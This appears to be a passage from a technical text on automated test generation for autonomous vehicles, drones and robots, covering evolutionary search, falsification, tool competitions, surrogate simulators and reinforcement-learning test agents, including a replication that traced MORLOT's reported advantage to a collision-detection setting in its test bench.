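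Failures that need a long sequence of events are the hardest for random generation to find. If a fault appears only after five particular actions in a row, and the simulated person picks each action from ten equally likely ones, a five-action test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering it. It takes about 300,000 such tests to have a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once. An engineer who already suspects the sequence can write a constraint that produces it, but the generator does not use earlier results to choose later tests, so a test in which the car stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian does not make similar tests more likely.

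## Search-based test generation

Search-based testing treats test generation as an optimisation problem. A fitness function scores each test, and a program searches the large space of possible tests for ones with better scores. If a test ends in a near miss, such as a car stopping ten centimetres from a pedestrian, the program changes the test slightly and tries again. Most such programs are evolutionary algorithms, which keep a group of tests (the population) and create new tests from the best of them.

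### How a program encodes and varies tests

A program can only vary a test that it can write as a list of values. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) uses two typical encodings. Its drone tests place boxes in the drone's way. Each test has 19 numbers: the number of boxes, then two coordinates, a length, a width, a height and a rotation for each of up to three boxes. The other system tested is a lane-keeping assistant, which steers a car along a road. Each test is a road, encoded as 17 curvature values that set how sharply each stretch bends and in which direction.

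An evolutionary algorithm then runs every test in the population and computes each test's fitness. Selection picks the parents, often by drawing a few tests at random and taking the best. Crossover combines two parents, for instance by joining the first eight curvature values of one road to the last nine of another. Mutation makes a random change, such as moving a box or turning every left bend into a right bend. The algorithm runs the children, compares them with the older tests, keeps the best for the next generation and repeats the cycle.

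Crossover can produce invalid tests, such as those with overlapping boxes or a road that crosses itself. Humeniuk and Khomh give these tests a low fitness so that they soon drop out of the population.

### Two generations by hand

The invented road can serve again, with the same speed (9 metres a second) and stopping distance (12 metres). A pedestrian waits at the kerb 90 metres along the road, 3 metres to the side of the car's centre line, so the car gets there after 10 seconds. This car has a fault and never brakes for pedestrians. A test has two values, the time $s$ at which the pedestrian sets off (0 to 10 seconds) and the walking speed $v$ (0.5 to 2.5 metres a second). When the car passes, the pedestrian's sideways position relative to the middle of the car is

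$$y = v(10 - s) - 3.$$

The fitness is $|y|$, and lower is better. At these speeds, $|y|$ is within 4% of the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian, if both are treated as points. The car is 2 metres wide, so it hits the pedestrian if $|y|$ is less than 1 metre.

| Generation | Test | Sets off (s) | Speed (m/s) | Fitness (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | Miss |
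| 0 | B | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Miss |
| 0 | C | 2.0 | 1.2 | 6.6 | Miss |
| 0 | D | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | Miss |
| 1 | E | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | Miss |
| 1 | F | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Miss |
| 2 | G | 8.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | Hit |
| 2 | H | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Hit |

The program draws tests A to D at random and selects the best two, B and D, as parents. In B the pedestrian is still 2 metres short of the centre line when the car passes, and in D the pedestrian is 5 metres beyond it. Crossover swaps their speeds, giving one test with a start time of 9.0 seconds and a speed of 2.0, and another with a start time of 6.0 seconds and a speed of 1.0. Both would score 1.0. Mutation then shifts each start time by 0.2 seconds to produce E and F. The shift makes both tests worse, but they are still better than their parents. The program keeps the best four of the six tests and drops A and C.

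E and F become the next parents. Programs usually apply crossover to only a fraction of pairs, and this pair skips it. Mutation makes the pedestrian in the copy of E set off 0.6 seconds earlier and the pedestrian in the copy of F walk slightly more slowly. Both new scenarios end in a collision.

Random generation would have done nearly as well on a problem this easy. For a given speed $v$, the start times that lead to a hit span $2/v$ seconds out of ten, so on average about 16% of random tests produce a hit. Eight random tests therefore have a 75% chance of at least one hit. Search is worth using when failures are much rarer than this but near misses are common enough to guide it.

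Although G has the better score, H is the more useful test. In G, the pedestrian enters the car's path when the car is 3.6 metres away, so a working car would have hit them too. In H, the car is 17.8 metres away and a working car would have stopped. A program that minimises distance is more likely to breed from G, and later generations may fill with collisions that no car could avoid.

### Flat and misleading scores

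Testers can correct a misleading score by building more of the requirement into it. In the example, H would rank above G if the score penalised any test in which the pedestrian enters the car's path less than 12 metres ahead of the car. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search on a similar crossing, varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance when the pedestrian sets off. They count a test as a failure only if the car comes within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving, because a car that has stopped just short has behaved correctly.

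A flat score is a different problem. If the fitness were 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, tests A to F would all score 0. The program could not rank B above A, and would generate tests at random until one produced a hit.

Falsification avoids most of this by deriving a graded score from the requirement. The tester writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time. For a requirement that some value $s(t)$ must always stay above a threshold $\epsilon$, the score is the robustness

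$$\rho = \min_t s(t) - \epsilon.$$

Humeniuk and Khomh require a drone to stay more than 1.5 metres from every obstacle. A flight's robustness is its closest distance to an obstacle minus 1.5, so a flight whose closest approach is 2.1 metres scores 0.6, and one that comes within 1.2 metres scores −0.3 and fails. In longer requirements, "always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. If the drone must also eventually get within a metre of its goal, and the first flight gets within 0.2 metres, that part scores 0.8 and the whole requirement scores 0.6.

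Falsification belongs with search-based testing because both change the inputs to lower a score. Falsification has its own research community, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers the latest round of a competition between falsification tools.

Noise is harder to remove. In a flaky simulator, the same test can score 0.3 on one run and 0.9 on the next, so a program that keeps the best of several hundred scores will often keep a test that scored well by chance. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) explain in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* that the organisers of the drone-testing competitions simulate each test they score three times and average the results. This makes the scores more reliable but triples the simulation time.

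### Several requirements at once

Most systems have more than one requirement, and combining them into one score can make the search neglect some of them. Humeniuk and Khomh use the lowest robustness of all the requirements. Suppose a car must keep at least 15% of its body inside the lane and stay at least a metre from pedestrians. The lane score can never exceed 0.85, while the pedestrian score may be 10 or 20 metres. The lowest score will nearly always be the lane score, so the search will target lane violations and neglect pedestrian ones. Rescaling the scores helps, but the search may still use its whole test budget on whichever requirement is easiest to break.

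Multi-objective search keeps the scores separate. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and the program ranks undominated tests first. This works well for two or three scores. But with $m$ unrelated scores, the chance that a given test beats another on all of them is $2^{-m}$, which is a quarter for two scores and 1 in 1,024 for ten. In a population of 20 tests with ten scores, at least 98% of the tests would be undominated on average, so the comparison would hardly guide the search.

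Many-objective search for testing gives each uncovered requirement its own objective. For each one, the program keeps the test that came closest to covering it, and breeds new tests from those it has kept. Once a test covers a requirement, the program stores that test and removes the objective. When the aim is to find failures, a requirement counts as covered when a test makes the system violate it. The search can handle ten or more objectives because no single test has to do well on all of them. But a requirement that no test can break remains an objective and takes up testing time until the search ends. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 method that combines many-objective search with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning.

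### Coverage, failures and different failures

Testers use search to raise coverage, to find failures, or to find failures that differ from each other. A fitness function that suits one of these aims may work poorly for the others. Searching with the distance score from the pedestrian example finds failures, but a hundred variants of test G would add almost nothing to situation coverage, and an engineer would learn little from the second variant.

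Coverage-guided fuzzing is search with coverage as the fitness function. A fuzzer mutates an existing input, runs the program, and keeps the new input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached. This counts as search because it uses the results of earlier tests to choose which inputs to vary, even though many fuzzers make little use of crossover. Fuzzing works very well on ordinary software, but on the code of a driving system it can soon run out of new branches to reach. In the example with the ten-statement controller, three daylight tests covered every statement, so a fuzzer guided by statement coverage would have kept no further inputs.

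Fuzzers for driving systems often favour tests that produce new behaviour rather than tests that execute new code. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes one such fuzzer, DoFuzz, which first runs the tests predicted to produce the most unfamiliar behaviour.

Novelty search goes further and drops the failure score altogether. A test's fitness is its average distance from the most similar tests found so far. This keeps the population varied, but the search may spend much of its time on unusual tests that cause no failures.

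Quality-diversity search uses both kinds of score. The tester chooses a few features of behaviour and divides each into intervals, producing a map of cells. The program picks a test from some cell, mutates it, runs the new test and measures its features to find its cell. It stores the new test if that cell is empty, and otherwise keeps whichever of the two tests has the better fitness. A map for the pedestrian example might use walking speed (above or below 1.5 metres a second) and the car's distance when the pedestrian enters its path (above or below 12 metres). G and H would then be in different cells, so the program would keep H however many variants of G it found.

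A behaviour map, unlike the York car's situation grid, usually requires a simulation to find a test's cell, so filling it takes a lot of computation. DeepHyperion-UAV, a quality-diversity tool, entered the 2024 drone competition, which allowed 200 simulations per mission. Shrinah and colleagues later rescored the entries. DeepHyperion-UAV had submitted 34 tests over three missions, while the highest-scoring entrant had submitted 181. The 200 simulations may have been too few for DeepHyperion-UAV.

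### Roads that make a car leave its lane

The best public comparison of these programs comes from a competition at a yearly workshop on search-based and fuzz testing. Each tool generates roads for a simulated car and gets credit for roads on which the car leaves its lane. Five tools entered in 2021, including Frenetic, the genetic algorithm that introduced the curvature encoding.

In that year the organisers measured the diversity of failures by sparseness, the average distance between pairs of failed tests. Sparseness can be higher for two tight clusters of failures than for an even spread. If 100 failures lie on a scale from 0 to 1, half of them at each end, their average distance is about 0.5, compared with 0.33 for failures spread evenly along the scale, even though the clustered set contains only two kinds of failure.

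In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) replaced sparseness with a map of four features: the range of directions in the road, its sharpest bend, the variation in steering, and how close the car drives to the edge of the lane. They measured these over the 30 metres before and after each failure and divided each feature into ten intervals, giving 10,000 cells. A tool's score is the number of cells its failures reached, divided by the number that at least one tool reached. Impossible cells therefore do not lower any tool's score, but the score depends on which other tools took part.

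The following year's organisers, Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), kept this map for half the score in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*. For the other half, they grouped similar failures into clusters and measured what share of the clusters each tool reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them.

Both editions tested the same two driving programs on a flat two-lane road in sunshine. BeamNG.AI, which comes with the simulator, is given the whole road in advance and drove at up to 70 kilometres an hour. It failed a test if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 kilometres an hour and failed if more than 10% of the car was outside the lane. Each tool ran five or six times on each program, with three hours per run.

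| Year | Tool | Method | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, Dave-2 | Final diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CRAG | Combinatorial | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| 2023 | RIGAA | Reinforcement learning and evolution | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| 2023 | WOGAN | Generative network | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| 2023 | EvoMBT | Model-based | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| 2023 | RoadSign | Multi-objective search | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
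| 2023 | Spirale | Search | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 2024 | CRAG | Combinatorial and search | 41.2 | 16.8 | 0.41 |
| 2024 | AmbieGenVAE | Evolution on a learned encoding | 48.8 | 2.3 | 0.24 |
| 2024 | OptAngle | Search on angles between segments | 167.2 | 3.0 | 0.13 |

The final scores of the two years are not comparable because the scoring formula changed. In 2024, OptAngle found about four times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as CRAG but had the lowest diversity on that program, so many of its failures must have been near-copies. The organisers handle such clusters by scoring distinct kinds of failure instead of counting failures, and this reversed the order of the tools.

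No tool that relied on search alone won in either year. CRAG systematically chooses combinations of road properties, then looks for concrete roads within each one. RoadSign and Spirale, which relied on search, found hardly any failures of BeamNG.AI. The organisers did not run a plain random generator, so the results rank the tools against each other but do not measure how much any of them improves on random testing.

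The generated roads may also be unrealistic. A generator rewarded for sending a car off the road at 70 kilometres an hour will tend to produce roads that no engineer would build. The organisers reject roads that intersect themselves, turn too sharply or leave the map, which rules out the worst cases but wastes some of the tools' effort. WOGAN generated over 700 roads per run against BeamNG.AI, and nearly half were invalid. DoFuzz is stricter and builds its scenarios from traffic patterns and trajectories in recorded driving data. These scenarios are easier to defend to an engineer, but they probably exclude some rare situations that nobody has recorded.

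The self-driving competition has since switched from generating roads to ordering existing ones so that failures appear early. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) used 32,580 roads, all from evolutionary generators, including Frenetic. Its measure of how early failures appear runs from near 0 to near 1, and a random order scores about 0.5. The only entrant averaged 0.79, but that average excludes the 35,659 of 41,600 test suites for which it failed to produce an order.

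### How the encoding affects the search

The encoding of a test can make the search easier or harder. When a road is encoded as 17 curvature values, most random roads are easy to drive, and a single mutation may completely change the road's shape further along. Humeniuk and Khomh tried to improve the encoding with a variational autoencoder, a relative of the network used on the radar processor, which turns each test into a list of numbers (a latent vector). The evolutionary algorithm varies these vectors, and the network decodes them into tests. Because the training also penalises irregular arrangements of the vectors, a small change to a vector should produce a small change to the test.

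The training data matter as much as the network. Humeniuk and Khomh ran a genetic algorithm 50 times to collect 10,000 tests that looked difficult, without running the simulator. They judged drone tests by the length of the route that a standard path planner found around the boxes, and road tests by the sharpest bend. Because the network is trained on these tests, its decoder tends to produce difficult tests from the start.

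Each method was run at least ten times, with 200 simulations per run for drones and two hours per run for roads. On drones, the new method found 12.2 times as many failures as random generation and 4.6 times as many as a genetic algorithm with the ordinary encoding. It also found 59% more than AmbieGen, an evolutionary tool that is a fairer comparison because it used the same quick-to-compute measure of difficulty but not the network. Another tool, TUMB, found about a third more failures than the new method, but their sparseness was less than half that of the new method's failures.

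On roads, the new method found 3 to 4.7 times as many failures as the others, with no clear difference in diversity. The ordinary genetic algorithm did not do significantly better than random generation ($p = 0.34$), so evolution by itself may gain very little if the encoding is poor.

The 2024 competition provides a partial check on this result because it included AmbieGenVAE, an earlier tool by the same researchers that also searched a latent space. In the researchers' experiment, the new method found 3.5 times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as CRAG. In the competition, AmbieGenVAE found only 18% more than CRAG on BeamNG.AI, and far fewer on Dave-2. The versions and time limits differed, but the 3.5-fold advantage should not be generalised. Such comparisons would be easier if the tools shared test formats and driving systems. *Drivora* (2026) provides a common base with 12 driving systems,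 but leaves its comparison of testing methods to future work.

### Replacing the simulator

A search has to score many candidate tests, and each score may take minutes of simulation. In their slides on *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, Shrinah and Bennett (2025) estimate that scoring 1,000 drone tests takes about 100 hours with a full simulator, 1.5 hours with a simplified one and 65 seconds with a neural network. The network is an example of a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the full simulator's results. The search can try thousands of tests on the surrogate and run only the most promising in the full simulator.

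Predicting test results with a fast simulator can help even without evolutionary search. Shrinah and Eder (2025) won the 2025 drone competition with a random generator, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*. Its rules place one box across the drone's path and another at right angles to the first, which forces the drone to fly an S-shaped path close to both. A simplified simulator, about ten times faster than the full one, runs the drone's real path planner but replaces the physics of flight with straight-line steps. The generator passes a test to the full simulator only if the simplified one predicts that the drone will come within 1.5 metres of a box.

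The scoring rules contributed to this result. A test earns more points the closer the drone comes to a box, and the organisers divide the points by the flight time and by the square of the number of boxes. With equal closeness and flight time, a test with three boxes earns 4/9 as many points as a test with two. The rules therefore favour simple tests, which are easier to understand and less contrived. PALM, a rival tool, ranked well behind the winner even though it had more tests confirmed as dangerous, 40 of the 60 scored.

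Shrinah and colleagues then trained a neural network on 2,716 random tests of one straight flight. For a new mission, they rotate and shift the boxes so that one leg lines up with the training flight. They then use the network to select random tests that have small predicted distances and differ from one another. The full simulator confirmed 375 of 900 tests (42%) as dangerous, compared with 265 of the 2,716 training tests (10%).

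However, the 900 tests do not include the 2,716 simulations used for training. If those are included, 375 dangerous tests from 3,616 simulations is again about 10%. The network therefore saves simulations only if testers reuse it on further missions, where its predictions may be poor. Its typical error was 0.5 metres on the training flight, 0.7 metres on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once, and about 1.4 metres on two missions that cross it several times, which is nearly as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. Running the chosen tests in the full simulator removes false alarms but cannot recover dangerous tests that the network rejected.

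The same experiment casts doubt on the common practice of measuring the diversity of tests by their inputs alone. Humeniuk and Khomh measured it this way, expecting different surroundings to lead to different behaviour. Under the 2026 competition rules, Shrinah and colleagues' tests ranked first of four on every mission for variety in the boxes, but only third or fourth for variety in the flight paths.

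A simplified simulator can also mislead a search. Sorokin and colleagues tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, on the pedestrian crossing. Their simplified simulator gives the car the exact positions of obstacles, while CARLA simulates the car's laser scanner. The two simulators gave the same result on most tests, but almost always because both reported a pass. They agreed least on failures, which are what a search looks for. SimFusion trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on a given test. If the classifier predicts agreement with high confidence, the test runs in the simplified simulator, and otherwise in CARLA. Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with three alternatives, using the same evolutionary algorithm, six runs of three hours each, and CARLA to confirm every failure.

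| Where the tests run | Tests per run | Confirmed failures per run | Failure clusters reached | Evenness across clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 663 | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| CARLA only | 360 | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| CARLA with a surrogate that predicts the scores | 310 | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% | 43% |

The faster simulator ran nearly twice as many tests as CARLA but found less than a quarter as many real failures. The surrogate found more than twice as many failures as CARLA, but in a small part of the space. SimFusion reached nearly every cluster, though unevenly, which suggests that it also produced many similar failures. It still missed some failures, since about 20% of a sample of tests that had passed in the faster simulator failed in CARLA. When Sorokin and colleagues included the time spent collecting training data, SimFusion's average time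 per failure over six runs rose from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the surrogate's 99.

About 60% of SimFusion's tests on this crossing were failures, but the program chose tests similar to earlier ones that had gone badly, so 60% is not the car's failure rate at crossings. The simple correction for weighted sampling does not work here, for the same reason it did not work with the York filter.

Most of these programs also fix every value of a test before the run begins and get a score only after it ends.

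## Reinforcement learning as a test generator

A reinforcement-learning test agent is a program that controls part of the system's surroundings, such as a pedestrian, another car or the weather, while the test is running. At each step it observes the state of the simulation, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many runs, it learns which actions lead to high rewards. Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, but here the agent learns to challenge the car, which stays the same.

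### How a test agent learns

The usual mathematical model of this set-up is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The probabilities account for how the car under test reacts, which the agent has to learn by trial and error.

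Most test agents learn by Q-learning, a method from 1989. Fontes and Gay (2022), in *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation*, surveyed 124 publications and found that those using reinforcement learning generally relied on it. The agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each of which is the total discounted reward it expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When an action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent updates the estimate:

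$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose that an agent on the invented road decides once a second whether the pedestrian waits at the kerb or steps out. It earns 10 if the pedestrian steps out when the car is 12 to 21 metres away, and nothing otherwise. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In the first run, the pedestrian waits when the car is 27 metres away and steps out a second later, when it is 18 metres away. Stepping out earns 10 and ends the test, so its estimate rises to $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Waiting earned nothing and led to a state that still looked worthless at the time, so its estimate stays at 0. In the second run, the pedestrian waits at 27 metres again. The reward is still 0, but the next state now offers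 an action worth 5:

$$Q(27\text{ m}, \text{wait}) \leftarrow 0 + 0.5\,[0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0] = 2.25.$$

Waiting now has value because it leads to a good moment to step out. With repetition, the two estimates approach 10 and 9. An evolutionary algorithm that scores only the whole test does not record which decision mattered.

The agent takes a random action with some probability $\epsilon$, because if it always took the action that looked best, it might never discover a better one. This probability usually starts high and falls as the agent learns. The table is useful only if the agent meets the same states again. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which can also estimate values for new states that resemble earlier ones.

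### Choosing actions during a run

A test agent can detect that the car has slowed down and keep the pedestrian waiting, rather than making the pedestrian step out at a fixed time.

The advantage grows with the number of decisions in a test. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tests a driving system with 17 possible actions at each of up to 2,500 steps, which allows $17^{2500}$ sequences. An evolutionary algorithm that encodes the whole sequence must choose one before the run. If it changes the action at step 50, the car may behave differently from then on, and the remaining 2,450 actions may no longer suit the situation. The test agent instead learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, so its later actions can adapt.

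Search can also encode a simple reactive rule instead of a fixed sequence. In SimFusion's pedestrian crossing, Sorokin and colleagues varied how far away the car is when the pedestrian sets off, so the test still works if the car is slow. Reinforcement learning is more useful when a test requires several interdependent decisions and the tester does not know how to write a rule for them.

### Rewards for coverage and rewards for failure

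The reward determines what the agent looks for. A coverage reward favours tests that exercise items on the coverage list, whether or not anything goes wrong. A failure reward favours tests that bring the system closer to breaking a requirement, for instance by shortening the time to a collision. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes how an agent with a failure reward changed the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and produced more unusual cases than random sampling.

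Rewarding the agent for new coverage causes a problem that rewarding it for failures does not. The same action in the same state produces a reward the first time but not the second, so the reward depends on history, which a Markov decision process does not allow. The tester can fix this by adding a record of the covered items to the state, but for a grid of 216 cells this record has $2^{216}$ possible values, far too many for a table. A simpler option is to reward the agent for how much each test covers by itself and to obtain variety in some other way.

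### Learning to cover a model of table assembly

In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) of the Bristol group extended the earlier handover task so that a person asks the robot BERT2 for four table legs, one at a time. The robot's program has 264 Python statements. Random actions seldom get far in this task because the person has to do the right things in the right order within a time limit.

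Araiza-Illan and colleagues modelled the person and the robot's program as belief-desire-intention agents. Each agent has beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has chosen to carry out). A separate controlling agent gives the others their beliefs, for example that the person will ask for two legs or will get bored. Running the model produces a sequence of actions, and the person's actions become an abstract test.

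Of the 38 possible beliefs, four set the number of legs, two set whether the person gets bored, and 32 set the eight combinations of gaze, pressure and location for each of the four legs. This gives $2^{38}$ sets of beliefs, about 275 billion, most of which produce uninteresting tests. Araiza-Illan and colleagues used Q-learning to pick good sets. Each action added a belief, and the reward depended on how many of the model's plans ran, out of 48 for the person and 12 for the robot. The reward was 100 for the highest coverage, 5 or 1 for nearly the highest, and −100 for poor coverage. The Q-value estimates settled after about 300 iterations, which took three hours. They then turned the best and second-best belief sets into 134 tests.

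They compared these with tests from belief sets they wrote by hand, tests from random belief sets, and random action sequences made without the model. The last three columns of the table give the share of tests that triggered the monitor for each requirement.

| How the tests were made | Tests | Reached the highest possible code coverage | Release the leg if the person is ready | Keep hold if the person is not ready | Do not close the hand near the person's |
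|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs written by hand | 138 | Yes | 66% | 72% | 100% |
| Random beliefs | 100 | Yes | 7% | 73% | 99% |
| Learned beliefs | 134 | Yes | 18% | 70% | 99% |
| Random actions, no model | 100 | No | 1% | 18% | 36% |

All three methods that used the model reached the highest possible code coverage, though random beliefs missed some branches. The main benefit of learning was therefore less manual work. The handwritten belief sets triggered the first requirement far more often than the learned ones, and only they revealed that the robot sometimes released a leg too slowly. All four methods found that the robot sometimes closed its hand too near the person's. Random actions had the lowest coverage but exposed this fault most often, in 20 of 100 tests, compared with 11 of 134 for learned beliefs.

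The estimates settled, but this is weak evidence that the agent had found the best belief sets. Araiza-Illan and colleagues reduced the learning rate by 10% at every iteration, so the estimates would eventually have stopped moving whatever the agent had learned. The agent also learned on the model before any simulation began, and every test was fixed before it was run on the robot's program. The study therefore tests a coverage reward, but not whether choosing actions during a run helps.

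A second paper from the same year supports the view that the model mattered more than the learning. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) used a slightly changed program and chose belief sets with handwritten constraints instead of reinforcement learning. These tests covered 92% of the code, the most of any of the methods. In 24 of 160 tests, the person asked for four legs and gave the right signals for at least one, which happened in none of the random tests.

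The learning study used learning as one of three ways to explore the model. Learning reached the same code coverage as the other two, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded in its favour. Franco-Vivo later wrongly cited the study as proof that constrained random and model-based tests together reach full coverage and outperform machine learning. Franco-Vivo also credits reinforcement learning in this study with better code coverage than tests derived from automata, a more conventional kind of formal model, but that comparison is in the second paper, which did not use reinforcement learning.

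### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a failure reward, and it looks for the most likely failure instead of just any failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that a tester can almost always make a car crash, for example by having an oncoming driver swerve into its lane at the last moment. Such a crash reveals little about the car. They therefore use a model of how probable each disturbance $x$ is in state $s$, and look for the sequence that maximises

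$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

among those that end in failure. The agent's reward is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the miss distance, such as the closest distance between two aircraft, and $R_E$ is a fixed non-negative bonus. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a higher total means a more probable sequence. Rewards are not discounted, because discounting would give early disturbances more weight than late ones.

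The relative sizes of these terms determine which outcome the agent prefers. If a pedestrian makes five moves, each with a probability of 0.5, and the car hits them, the logarithms add up to −3.5. If one of the moves is instead a sudden sprint with a probability of 0.001, the total is −9.7, so the agent prefers the ordinary collision, as it should. If the pedestrian makes five normal moves, each with a probability of 0.9, and the car misses by two metres, the total is −2.5, made up of −0.5 for the moves and −2 for the miss. When $R_E$ is 0, the agent prefers this miss to both collisions. A bonus of 10 puts the collisions ahead. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that $R_E$ is generally 0, so the tester has to make the miss penalty large enough to rank failures above misses. That paper also changes the reward to include the severity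 of a failure, which the original reward ignores.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had only a compiled program and could not read its internal state, so their agent chose a new random seed at each step, which the simulator used to draw the pilots' next movements from a realistic model. The agent could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences and explores the branches with the best rewards more often, but still tries branches it has seldom visited. Replaying works only if the same seeds always lead to the same state, so the method would be hard to use in a simulator as flaky as CARLA.

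The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each. In 18 of them, the agent found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The 18% is the share of searches that found a near mid-air collision, not the system's failure rate. A later prototype had a failure rate of about 1.7 in 10,000 across nearly six million simulated encounters. The other 82 searches do not show that those encounters were safe, because the agent may have missed a collision.

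Several of the failures had a useful explanation. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the warning, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Others were less useful. In one of these, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply, a combination that Lee and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice. Yet its probability density under the model was about twelve times that of the altitude-crossing encounter. Densities of encounters with different starts and lengths are not strictly comparable, but a failure described as "most likely" is only most likely according to the model.

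Lee and colleagues also describe a version for comparing two systems. It runs both in parallel with the same seeds and rewards the agent when the new system fails but the old one does not. An engineer can use this to check whether an update has introduced a weakness.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) generalises the method so that testers can replace tree search with other reinforcement-learning algorithms. When *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently. The paper recommends more realistic pedestrians and a stricter definition of failure for future work. Some collisions are unavoidable, such as when a pedestrian walks into a stopped car. A later variant by Corso and colleagues changed the reward to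 favour varied, avoidable collisions.

### MORLOT and its replication

MORLOT, which Ul Haq and colleagues built, has become an important test case for this approach because another group repeated the experiment. It combines Q-learning with many-objective search and keeps a separate Q-table for each requirement. The system under test was TransFuser, an end-to-end driving model, running in CARLA on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. At every step, the agent could slightly change the throttle or steering of the vehicle in front, the speed or direction of a pedestrian, or the rain, fog or light. It tried to make TransFuser violate six requirements, including staying in the lane, avoiding collisions and reaching the destination on time.

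For most requirements, the reward was one divided by a distance, such as the gap between the two vehicles, or a million if the requirement was violated. MORLOT chose its next action from the table for whichever requirement, among those not yet violated, had just produced the highest reward. In ten four-hour runs on each road, it found violations of significantly more requirements than random generation and two evolutionary tools did. It made TransFuser collide with the vehicle in front in every run on the straight road and the left turn. The other methods caused no such collisions on any road.

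Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that the random generator's zeros came from a switch in the test bench called "RL", which determined how the bench detected collisions. With the switch on, the default, the bench calculated the distance between objects and recorded a collision for random tests only if this distance reached zero. But in most real collisions, the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it. MORLOT did not have this problem because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever the simulator's collision sensor detected contact. Turning the switch off let the random generator use the same sensors.

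Giamattei and colleagues ran MORLOT and both versions of the random generator 20 times on each of the three routes. Each run lasted four hours, for a total of 720 hours of computing. The table shows the mean number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensors | Random, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
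| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT and the random generator without sensors reproduced the original results. With sensors, the random generator was statistically indistinguishable from MORLOT in how many requirements it broke and how quickly. Each method broke between two and four of the six requirements in a run. The original advantage therefore came from how the bench detected collisions.

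Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun the two evolutionary tools. Both had also recorded zero collisions with the vehicle in front, so the same setting may have put them at a disadvantage too. If it did, the original experiment is poor evidence that choosing actions during a run works better than fixing them beforehand.

MORLOT learned so little for two main reasons. The first was how its Q-table stored states. Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding speeds and dividing the road into a grid so that states would recur. But in the code that Giamattei and colleagues examined, a state was a string of 19 continuous values. Two states that differed only in the last decimal place had separate rows, so the table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The agent hardly ever met a state it had seen before, so it could not use what it had learned.

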